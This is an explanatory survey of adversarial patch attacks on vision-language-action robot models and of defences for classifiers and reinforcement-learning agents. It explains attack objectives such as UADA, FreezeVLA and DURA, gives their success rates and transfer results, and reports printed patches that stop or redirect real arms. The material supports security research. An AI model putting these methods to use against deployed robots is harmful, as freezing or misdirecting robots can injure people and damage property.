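A VLA model takes in a camera image and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate". *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh et al., 2025) describes its three usual parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, one for each small region, and a language encoder does the same for the pieces of the instruction. A large vision-language model combines the two lists and produces an action. The robot carries out the action, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats.

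OpenVLA, an open model that most of the attacks below use, controls a robot arm with seven numbers per step. Three change the hand's position, three its rotation, and one opens or closes the gripper. As Wang, Han and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), the model divides the range of each movement value into 256 equal intervals, with one token for each. Predicting a value is then a classification problem with 256 classes. The model picks the most likely token, and a decoder turns it back into a movement.

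Each value therefore has a least likely token, which an attacker could use as the target in the iterative least-likely class method. Because the tokens depend on one another, choosing the least likely token for each of the seven values may not give the least likely action overall.

### Why the least likely token may be a poor target

Suppose a movement value runs from −1 to 1, so that each token covers about 0.008, and the correct movement is 0.2. An adjacent token changes the movement by 0.008, which would rarely matter. A token ten places away changes it by 0.08, but the largest possible change is 1.2. If the least likely token were ten places away, an attack that made the policy choose it would achieve less than 7% of the possible deviation.

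A well-trained model probably gives the correct token's close neighbours more probability than most other tokens, so the least likely token will seldom be right next to the correct one. Beyond those neighbours, the ranking is a poor guide to distance from the correct token, because cross-entropy treats the tokens as unrelated classes and training hardly adjusts probabilities that are already tiny. If the training demonstrations contain many full-speed movements, the model may even give the end of the range more probability than a rarely used value closer to the correct token.

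An attack that only lowers the correct token's probability can succeed by producing a neighbouring token that encodes nearly the same movement, much as an attack on an image classifier can succeed by making it mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Distance is easier to measure between movements than between image classes, so an attacker can use it directly instead of relying on low probability. None of the published attacks compared here targets the least likely token.

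### The farthest movement

Wang, Han and colleagues' main attack, UADA, aims at whichever end of the range is farther from the correct movement. This is also the target that the least-likely rule gives for a Gaussian policy centred on the correct movement. But UADA does not simply raise the probability of the end token. It computes the average movement under the model's probabilities and reduces its squared distance from the far end:

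v_avg = Σ_b p_b v_b

L = (v_avg − v_far)²

Here p_b is the probability of token b, v_b is the movement it stands for, and v_far is the far end of the range. Any shift of probability towards that end reduces the loss, even if the token for v_far remains unlikely.

An attack can shift the average predicted movement without changing what the robot does, because the robot executes the most probable movement. If the model gives 60% probability to a movement of 0.2 and 40% to −1, the average is −0.28, but the robot still moves by 0.2. UADA also requires the correct movements from recorded demonstrations, whereas the least-likely rule requires only the model's output.

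The study compares UADA with three other objectives. One lowers the probability of the correct token. UPA turns the robot's hand away from its correct direction. TMA raises the probability of a token the attacker has chosen, in this case the token for zero movement. TMA's loss has the same form as that of the least-likely class method, but its target is different.

All four are patch attacks. Each replaces a square covering about 5% of the camera image. The attacks limit the area of the change but not its size at each pixel, so the patch can be plainly visible. The tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten household tasks each, and run each task 50 times.

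The table gives average failure rates when the attacks target the three position values. In the "simulated data" columns, the patch comes from an OpenVLA model trained for one LIBERO suite. In the "real data" columns, it comes from the general OpenVLA model and recordings of real robots, but the tests still run in simulation. Deviation is the change in movement as a percentage of the largest possible change.

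| Objective | Deviation, simulated data | Failures, simulated data | Deviation, real data | Failures, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 23.5 | – | 23.5 |
| Random patch | – | 28.3 | – | 28.3 |
| Suppress the correct token | 11.4 | 99.5 | 23.8 | 78.8 |
| Farthest movement (UADA) | 17.9 | 100 | 27.7 | 100 |
| Wrong direction (UPA) | 14.5 | 89.7 | 26.9 | 70.7 |
| Zero movement (TMA) | – | 100 | – | 86.6 |

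The average of 78.8% comes from Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, who set the earlier results beside their own.

With simulated data, suppressing the correct token already makes almost every task fail, so choosing a better target can barely raise the failure rate. UADA causes larger deviations than simple suppression, and more failures when the patch comes from a different model and dataset. Its deviation is still less than a third of the largest possible. UPA moves the robot further off course than simple suppression does but causes fewer failures, so a larger deviation does not always make a task more likely to fail.

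Tests of TMA with different target values support the same conclusion. When the attack targeted only the first position value, using simulated data, a target of zero made 99.5% of tasks fail. The supplement to the 2025 version of the paper reports failure rates of 82.5% for a target of 0.5, 87.8% for −0.5, 78.4% for 1 and 74.2% for −1. The attack missed the extreme targets by more, which may explain part of the decline. An arm that barely moves along one axis will also run out of time, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

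The failure rate doesn't distinguish between an arm that stays still and one that swings violently. Wang, Han and colleagues prefer large deviations because large movements are more likely to hurt someone or break something. This is a reasonable argument for UADA, but it can't be tested with a task score.

Some values also matter little to the task. TMA aimed at rotation around one axis caused failures in 67.6% of tasks with simulated data, compared with over 99% for each position value. Picking up a bowl does not require that rotation, so holding it at zero changes nothing important. An attacker cannot identify such values from probability or distance and would need some estimate of their effect on the task.

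### A stop token

In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) choose the target token for its effect on the robot. Their attack raises the probability of a token that stops the robot, either by ending the action sequence or, in OpenVLA, by meaning "do nothing". They argue that a stationary robot can also do harm, for example by halting during surgery, and that people may think it has finished its task. If the camera is on the robot, freezing also keeps the view still, so the robot's own movement does not spoil the perturbation.

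FreezeVLA is the closest of these attacks to Kurakin and colleagues' method. It takes the same kind of clipped steps from the clean image, changing each pixel value by at most four brightness levels. The attacker has the model's parameters but does not know which instruction the user will give, so the attack uses many instructions at once. It also rewrites them with synonyms that make freezing less likely, then looks for an image that still causes freezing.

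The next table shows how often an image froze the model under an instruction the attack had not used, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Model | One instruction | 20 random instructions | 20 generated instructions | Generated and rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 17.0 | 92.0 | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| SpatialVLA | 20.1 | 49.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| π₀ | 2.5 | 25.4 | 49.1 | 59.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from using more instructions and varying them more. Rewriting them adds only two or three points, except on π₀. On SpatialVLA, the attack almost never worked when limited to one brightness level, but with a limit of eight levels it worked more than 95% of the time on average.

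These percentages count frozen outputs rather than failed tasks, so the OpenVLA results that Han and colleagues list in a table of task failures are not strictly comparable with the other rows. The π₀ result is also hard to interpret, because *FreezeVLA* describes π₀ as producing continuous movements but also as ending its action sequence with a token. The experiment may have used π₀-FAST, a variant that outputs tokens.

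### A chosen movement or a different task

Han and colleagues' attack, DURA, also steers the robot towards a movement the attacker specifies, using a patch that looks like an ordinary object or picture. The attack uses the model's parameters or, in a black-box version, only the movements that the model returns.

With access to the models' parameters, DURA made OpenVLA and π₀-FAST fail every LIBERO task. The black-box version also produced a 100% failure rate on π₀-FAST, and 86.0% or 79.3% on OpenVLA, depending on the data used to make the patch. A patch with no attack in it raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, so the attack accounts for only part of that model's failures. The default black-box attack requires about 205,000 queries per patch, which a service could notice or limit.

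TMA was highly effective against OpenVLA but made π₀-FAST fail only 58.0% of the time. A π₀-FAST token encodes part of a compressed stretch of movement rather than one interval of a single value, so the distance between two tokens has no simple meaning, and UADA's average over tokens would not apply directly.

Han and colleagues define a separate measure, the share of steps on which the robot's movement matches the target, because failure rates do not show whether the robot made the chosen movement.

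Making a robot complete a different task is harder than making it repeat one movement, because the right movements depend on where the arm already is. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes an attack, TRACO, that updates its target movements to suit the positions the robot reaches under attack. Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack replanned after every step for a similar reason. On a real arm told to pick up a toy bee, TRACO's printed patch made it pick up a watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an attack with fixed target movements. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few trials it could easily be due to chance.

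### No target action

Xu and colleagues' attack, EDPA, has an objective with two parts. One changes how closely the image vectors match the instruction vectors, and the other moves the image vectors away from those of the clean image. Neither part refers to the robot's movements. The attacker needs the encoders' parameters but not those of the much larger model that chooses the action.

The table gives failure rates on LIBERO, averaged over the four suites. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements.

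| Model | No patch | Random patch | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| π₀ | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |

In the same tests, UADA and UPA each made OpenVLA fail about 97% of the time. An attack with no target action did at least as well as these two, which were designed around the arm's movements, but again all the failure rates were too close to 100% to differ much.

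One reason may be that these attacks exploit the same weakness. Both research groups noticed that their patches resembled parts of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that the visual encoders have overfitted to the arm, which appears in almost every training image. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) examined the encoder's output under UADA and found strong robot-like features where the patch was and much weaker ones than before where the real arm was. UADA's objective is defined only in terms of movements, but the patch seems to work by misleading the model about where the robot is.

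OpenVLA-OFT and π₀ were harder to disrupt. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' second camera, on the robot's wrist, and note that π₀ was trained with wrist images from the start. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the camera's effect.

### Policies that output continuous movements

When a policy outputs movements directly as numbers, the attacker has no token probabilities to rank. The attacker can still push the movement away from its normal value, as the telesurgery study did, or disrupt the representations the policy uses to compute it.

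Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They change the last internal representation before the policy produces its movements, without choosing a wrong movement as a target. They compute one patch on FastWAM, a world action model (a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change), then apply it unchanged to four other policies without access to their parameters.

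In the simulation, the patch is a square sheet, 25 centimetres wide, lying under an object the robot has to handle. The table shows average failure rates on LIBERO for one version of the attack.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 4.5 | 37.8 | 64.8 |
| LaWAM | 1.0 | 7.8 | 58.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5 | 14.0 | 58.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8 | 12.5 | 50.8 |
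| π₀ | 7.0 | 23.8 | 75.8 |

The patch did more damage to π₀ than to the model it was developed on. It also caused more failures in π₀ than EDPA did with access to π₀'s own encoders. This suggests that π₀'s relative robustness to EDPA was specific to that test, but it does not prove that one objective is better, because the two studies place their patches differently.

Much of the effect depends on where the patch is placed. With the same patch elsewhere on the table, π₀'s failure rate was between 23% and 50%, and the other four policies failed at most about 25% of the time. In six tasks with two movable objects, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object. The robots completed 10 of 300 attempts, but they handled the first object correctly in 87% of the failed ones. The attacker could therefore choose which part of a task would fail without specifying any movement.

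### Patches carried over to other models

Attacks transfer most easily between models with a common origin. Wang, Han and colleagues ran most of their tests on OpenVLA models other than the one used to make the patch, and task failure rates under UADA stayed close to 100%. Developers often fine-tune a public model for their own robot, so an attacker who has the public version may not need the private one.

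The same patches had much less effect on LLaRA, a VLA model from a different family. The largest increase in its failure rate was 15.3 percentage points, from 11.9% to 27.2%. The comparison did not include a random patch, so some of that increase may come from having any unfamiliar object in the image.

Results for UPA-RFAS, an attack designed to transfer between models, also vary with the models tested. In Han and colleagues' tests on π₀-FAST, its failure rate was 26.0%, only about five percentage points above that of an ordinary patch. Liu and colleagues recomputed the attack on FastWAM and tested it on π₀, where it caused 51.0% of tasks to fail, compared with 23.8% for a random patch. The two studies used different victim models and patch placements, but their results show why a single transfer rate is weak evidence about VLA models in general.

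As with targeted attacks on image classifiers, attacks that redirect a robot to another task transfer worse than those that only disrupt it. Across variants of the InstructVLA model, the best version of TRACO's attack succeeded in at most 12.0% of cases.

### Printed patches and real robots

Attacks have been less reliable on physical robots than in simulation. Wang, Han and colleagues placed a UADA patch in front of an industrial arm with one fixed webcam and gave it tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. Of the tasks that OpenVLA could complete without the patch, 43% failed with it, compared with close to 100% in simulation. Printing, lighting and viewing angle probably account for some of the difference.

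Han and colleagues showed more direct control of a Franka arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm stopped when their printed patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This closely links the stops to the patch, but one demonstration does not show how often the attack would work.

An attacker may also not know in advance what the camera will see. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind UADA) describes a fixed patch computed from only the first part of a robot's movement. The paper reports that the patch continued to disrupt the rest of the task in simulation and on real robots.

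## Training models to resist the attack

Adversarial training puts attacked inputs into a model's training data so that the model learns to resist them. Its success depends heavily on how well the attack used in training searches for harmful changes.

### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on batches of 32 images. In each batch, they replaced 16 images with versions attacked by the one-step least-likely class method, keeping the correct labels. They computed these attacks using the network's current weights and drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for every attacked image. A network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value.

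The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Attack in the test | Ordinary network, ε = 16 | Trained network, ε = 2 | Trained network, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely class | 29.5 | 73.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterative least-likely class | 0.7 | 29.1 | 1.5 |
| Basic iterative | 25.9 | 30.0 | 23.2 |

Adversarial training removed almost all the damage from the one-step attack and lowered accuracy on clean images only from 78.4% to 77.6%. It gave almost no protection against the iterative version, although both versions choose the target in the same way. At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against the basic iterative method.

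Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples. This took much more computation, lowered accuracy on clean images and produced no robustness. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. When they doubled the number of filters in each layer, training on one-step examples brought accuracy under one-step attacks close to accuracy on clean images. Under iterative attacks, no network they trained came close to its accuracy on clean images.

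They concluded that training with any of their one-step methods protects a network against all the others, but their comparison only partly supports this. They attacked differently trained networks with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 16. Accuracy was 36.7% without adversarial training, 72.2% after training with the least likely class as the target, and 72.5% after training with random targets. Training that pushed images away from the network's predicted class raised accuracy only to 40.0%, and training with random noise did not help.

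### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network using the fast gradient sign method. At ε = 16, the network classified 87.0% of attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones, so the attack must have corrected its answer on at least 10.4% of the images.

This is called label leaking. It happens because the fast gradient sign method computes the perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation can reveal that label. In the toy classifier with two pixels, the method changes the image (10, 10) by (+ε, −ε) if the true class is dog or plane, and by (−ε, +ε) if it is wolf. A network that learned to recognise the second pattern could classify the image as a wolf without using anything else in the picture. Real perturbations are more complicated, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that a single step is still predictable enough for a network to learn.

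The least-likely class method avoids label leaking because it never uses the true label. A network trained and tested with the one-step version correctly classified 72.0% of attacked images and 77.3% of clean images. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations vary more.

Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier digit classifier also leaked labels, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more errors than that, which hid the leaking.

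### Hidden gradients

Using the least likely class prevents label leaking, but one-step training has another flaw. It trains a network to have a low loss on images produced by a single gradient step. The network can achieve this by resisting small changes, or by gradient masking, which means making the gradient at the clean image a poor guide to which changes would fool it, so that the step does little harm.

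*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports this outcome in the network produced by one-step training. The table gives error rates in percent on 10,000 images, with a budget of about 16 brightness levels. Both networks misclassify 22.0% of clean images.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One least-likely class step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
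| The same step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| A random step, then a least-likely class step | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Two least-likely class steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |

An attacker who has the ordinary network's parameters does much better against it than one who doesn't. But Inception v4's gradient did more damage to the network trained to resist the attack than that network's own gradient did. The trained network's gradient was also a poor basis for attacking other models.

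In the attack with a random step, the attacker first moves every pixel value up or down at random by half the budget, then takes a least-likely class step with the other half. This attack needs only one gradient, yet it raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, more than two gradient steps did. A random direction was therefore a better first step than the gradient at the clean image.

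The gradient's average length was 0.17 in the trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one, so it had not vanished. The loss surface bends sharply near the clean image, which makes the slope there a poor guide to the loss farther away. An iterative attack soon leaves this region and computes new gradients outside it, which helps explain why one-step training offers little protection against iterative attacks.

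Tramèr and colleagues responded with ensemble adversarial training, which computes some of the training attacks on other, fixed networks, so the network being trained can't weaken them by distorting its own gradient. They then tested the trained models on adversarial images computed on networks that had played no part in training. The most damaging of these attacks caused errors on 51.2% of images for an ordinary Inception v3, 40.8% after one-step training and 33.4% after ensemble training. Error on clean images rose by about two points.

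The most robust ensemble-trained network came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which attackers did not have its parameters. When attackers had the parameters, the iterative least-likely class method still caused about as many errors on the ensemble-trained networks as on the earlier network.

### What replaced one-step training

The main alternative trains on attacks that come closer to the worst change within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as

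min over the weights of the average of [ max J(X′, y_true), with X′ within ε of X ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and projected gradient descent approximates its solution. Each training image requires one gradient for every attack step, so the method takes a lot of computation. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) describes multi-step training as the best defence known at the time and reports that it avoids gradient masking. The robust digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues attacked with random restarts was trained this way.

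In an early test, adding a random start to one-step training was not enough to protect a model against an iterative attack. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on attacks that took a random step followed by a fast gradient sign step. It classified more than 90% of digits correctly under that attack, but only 18.0% under projected gradient descent with 20 steps.

Later work tried to fix one-step training because it takes much less computation than multi-step training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) adds penalties to the training loss to reduce gradient masking. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) attributes the masking to overfitting on one-step examples. It counters this with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, at a rate that changes during training. The paper reports robustness similar to that of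 multi-step training in much less time.

### Training policies on the lowest-value action

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* applies adversarial training to agents. It starts with an agent that has already learned its task, then trains it further as follows:

1. At each time step, compute an altered observation that pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value.
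2. Let the agent choose its action from the altered observation.
3. Carry out that action in the true state, and update the agent's network from the reward and the next state.

The paper uses this method with double DQN and DDPG. A double DQN's lowest-value action is also its least likely one, so training it this way closely resembles Kurakin and colleagues' training on least-likely class images.

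The paper compared agents trained to resist the attack with ordinary agents trained for the same number of steps. It tested both in environments with altered physics, such as a different cart mass or pole length in cart-pole. The resistant agents earned more reward over a wide range of settings in cart-pole and on two simulated robots. In mountain car, they did better mainly when the engine was only just strong enough to climb the hill, because a weaker engine made the task impossible and the ordinary agent also succeeded with a stronger one.

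These results support the paper's aim of making agents robust to physical changes. The reasoning is that the attack leads the agent into the worst episodes, so training on those episodes resembles preparing for unfavourable conditions. But the tests do not measure how well the trained agents resist the attack itself, which alters observations rather than physics. The paper does cite Kos and Song, who retrained agents under attack and found them more resilient.

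### Why training under attack is harder for agents

An attack on a training image affects only that image, but an attack on an agent changes its action, which changes the states it visits and the data it learns from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how perturbations compound over an episode, so that a strong attack can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while a weak attack produces little robustness.

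In mountain car, the attack can prevent the agent from learning. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, and the episode ends after at most 500 steps. If the attack always keeps the car from the goal, every episode returns −500 whatever the agent does, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

Starting with a trained agent, as the lowest-value method does, makes this less likely. Another method periodically adds altered states to the stored experience from which a DQN learns. It chooses alterations that make the network's value estimates as inconsistent as possible with the rewards and next states. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) attributes this method to Behzadan and Munir.

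Training under attack can also be dangerous outside a simulator. Xiong and colleagues point out that a robot may fall or damage itself while gathering training data.

### Limiting changes in the policy's output

A defender can also train the policy to respond in nearly the same way to similar observations. Zhang and colleagues' upper limit on lost reward implies that an attack can't do much harm if it barely changes the action distribution. Their defence adds a term to the training loss that penalises the largest change in the policy's output that an attacker could cause within the budget. Finding that change exactly takes a lot of computation, so practical versions approximate it.

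Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, build the limit into the policy network by making it 1-Lipschitz, which here means that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value. Each unit adds an adjustable number to each of its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts the results by size and computes a weighted sum. The weights are positive and add up to no more than one, so no layer can amplify the largest change in its inputs.

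Because of this property, no attack within the budget can change the agent's choice if the highest action score leads the next by more than 2ε. For example, if the top two scores are 0.50 and 0.44, an attack with ε = 0.02 can at most lower the first to 0.48 and raise the second to 0.46, so the choice stays the same.

Nie and colleagues' method, SortRL, trains a Lipschitz network by imitation. They first train an ordinary agent and record its choices in 100,000 game states. The Lipschitz network then learns to copy these choices, with an added loss that widens the correct action's lead over the other actions up to a set threshold. SortRL does not require an attack during training.

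The next table shows average scores in RoadRunner under a ten-step projected gradient descent attack that pushed the agent away from its preferred action. SA-DQN uses Zhang and colleagues' penalty, and the two RADIAL agents use a training loss based on calculated limits on an attack's effect.

| Agent | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
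| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |
| SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 39,766 | 40,905 |

The penalty works well when the attacker can change each pixel value by one brightness level, but at five levels SA-DQN loses 93% of its score, while SortRL loses about 6%. At one level, Nie and colleagues could guarantee that 99.98% of SortRL's actions would stay the same under any attack, whichever action it targeted, compared with 60.2% of SA-DQN's. The scores at five levels are weaker evidence because a different attack might do more damage than the one tested.

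Smoothness hurts performance when a good policy needs to react sharply to small differences. Without an attack, SortRL scored slightly below an ordinary agent in mountain car and lunar lander. Nie and colleagues suggest that the loss that widens the preferred action's lead over the others may restrict what the network can express.

### Detecting and cleaning observations

The defence by Xiong and colleagues leaves the policy unchanged and puts two networks in front of it. A detector learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations. If its reproduction differs from the current observation by more than a threshold, the detector reports an attack, and a denoiser estimates the true observation for the policy to use.

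The denoiser needs attacked observations for training, but the robot doesn't have to act on them. Xiong and colleagues record observations during normal operation and compute the attacks on these recordings afterwards. They use two attacks. One moves the policy's action as far as possible from its normal value, and the other lowers the Q-value of the action the policy takes.

In a test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the attack on the action's normal value reduced a PPO agent's reward to 271. With the defence, the agent scored 2,615 under the same attack, compared with 3,201 without an attack. Across five robots and two training algorithms, the defended agents kept at least 91% of their original reward in normal conditions.

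The defence also helped against attacks the denoiser had not been trained on. On Hopper, it raised the PPO agent's reward from 247 to 3,068 under a trained attacker, and from 217 to 2,751 under a version of Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack. But protection was uneven even against the Q-value attack, which the denoiser had been trained on. Under that attack, a defended PPO agent controlling the Ant robot scored only 1,042.

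Xiong and colleagues compared their defence with ATLA, which trains an agent and an attacker in turn. Their defence had a higher average reward under attack in six of ten cases. However, five of the ten cases used the training algorithm TD3, while ATLA uses PPO. In the five PPO cases, their defence had a higher average reward on only two robots and a higher worst result on only one.

When the attacker could target the detector, denoiser and policy together, the largest further loss of reward was 28%, but in several tests the agent did better than before, once by 63%. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the earlier attack, so these increases mean that the search missed stronger attacks. The detector and denoiser also contain random elements, which make gradients harder to use. The worst further loss may therefore be larger than 28%.

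### Testing defended policies with learned attackers

Defences can look much stronger against simple attacks than against attackers that learn from the victim's rewards. Sun and colleagues tested three defended agents on simulated robots. SA-PPO uses Zhang and colleagues' penalty. The ATLA agent trains against the SA-RL attacker and also uses memory and a penalty. PA-ATLA trains against PA-AD, the attacker with a director and an actor. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

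| Robot | Defence | No attack | Largest change | Lowest value | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

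On Ant, the largest-change attack hardly affects any of these agents, and SA-PPO scores higher under it than without an attack. The ATLA agent keeps about 70% of its reward under SA-RL, the type of attacker it trained against, but loses nearly all of it under PA-AD.

Robustness carried over better in the other direction. On Ant, PA-ATLA scored almost as high as ATLA against SA-RL, even though it hadn't trained against that attack. On Hopper, PA-ATLA scored somewhat lower than ATLA against SA-RL, which lowered its return more than the attacker it had trained against did. Even so, PA-ATLA had the highest worst-case return of the three defences on all four robots in the study.

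These results and those of Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the strength of the search can matter more than the target. Training a classifier on one-step least-likely-class examples protected it from a one-step attack with a different objective, but not from an iterative attack on the same target. None of these tests on policies varies only the target, so they can't show whether training against the lowest-value action would protect an agent from an iterative attack on its least likely action.

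*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) similarly describes the earlier penalty methods as not robust enough against stronger attacks. It presents alternating training with a learned attacker as the next development.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each defence in each environment against 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 that steer the agent towards low-value actions. Each attacker plays 1,000 episodes. The paper contrasts this with earlier evaluations that used 30, 50 or 216 attackers.

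A small search can easily miss a serious weakness. If one attacker in 100 would find it, 30 independent attackers have a 26% chance of finding it. The chance rises to 89% with 216 attackers and nearly 100% with 2,328. Attackers of the same type are not fully independent, so even a large number of them can all miss the same weakness. The paper selects its agents by testing them under attack and reports the best one for each method, so its results show what a defence can achieve rather than what a typical training run produces.

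*RoAd-RL* (2026) provides a shared library and benchmark for attacks and defences, which should make results from different groups easier to compare. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* instead aims to guarantee a minimum level of performance when observations are altered. Such a guarantee would hold against every attack within the stated budget, including attacks nobody has tried.
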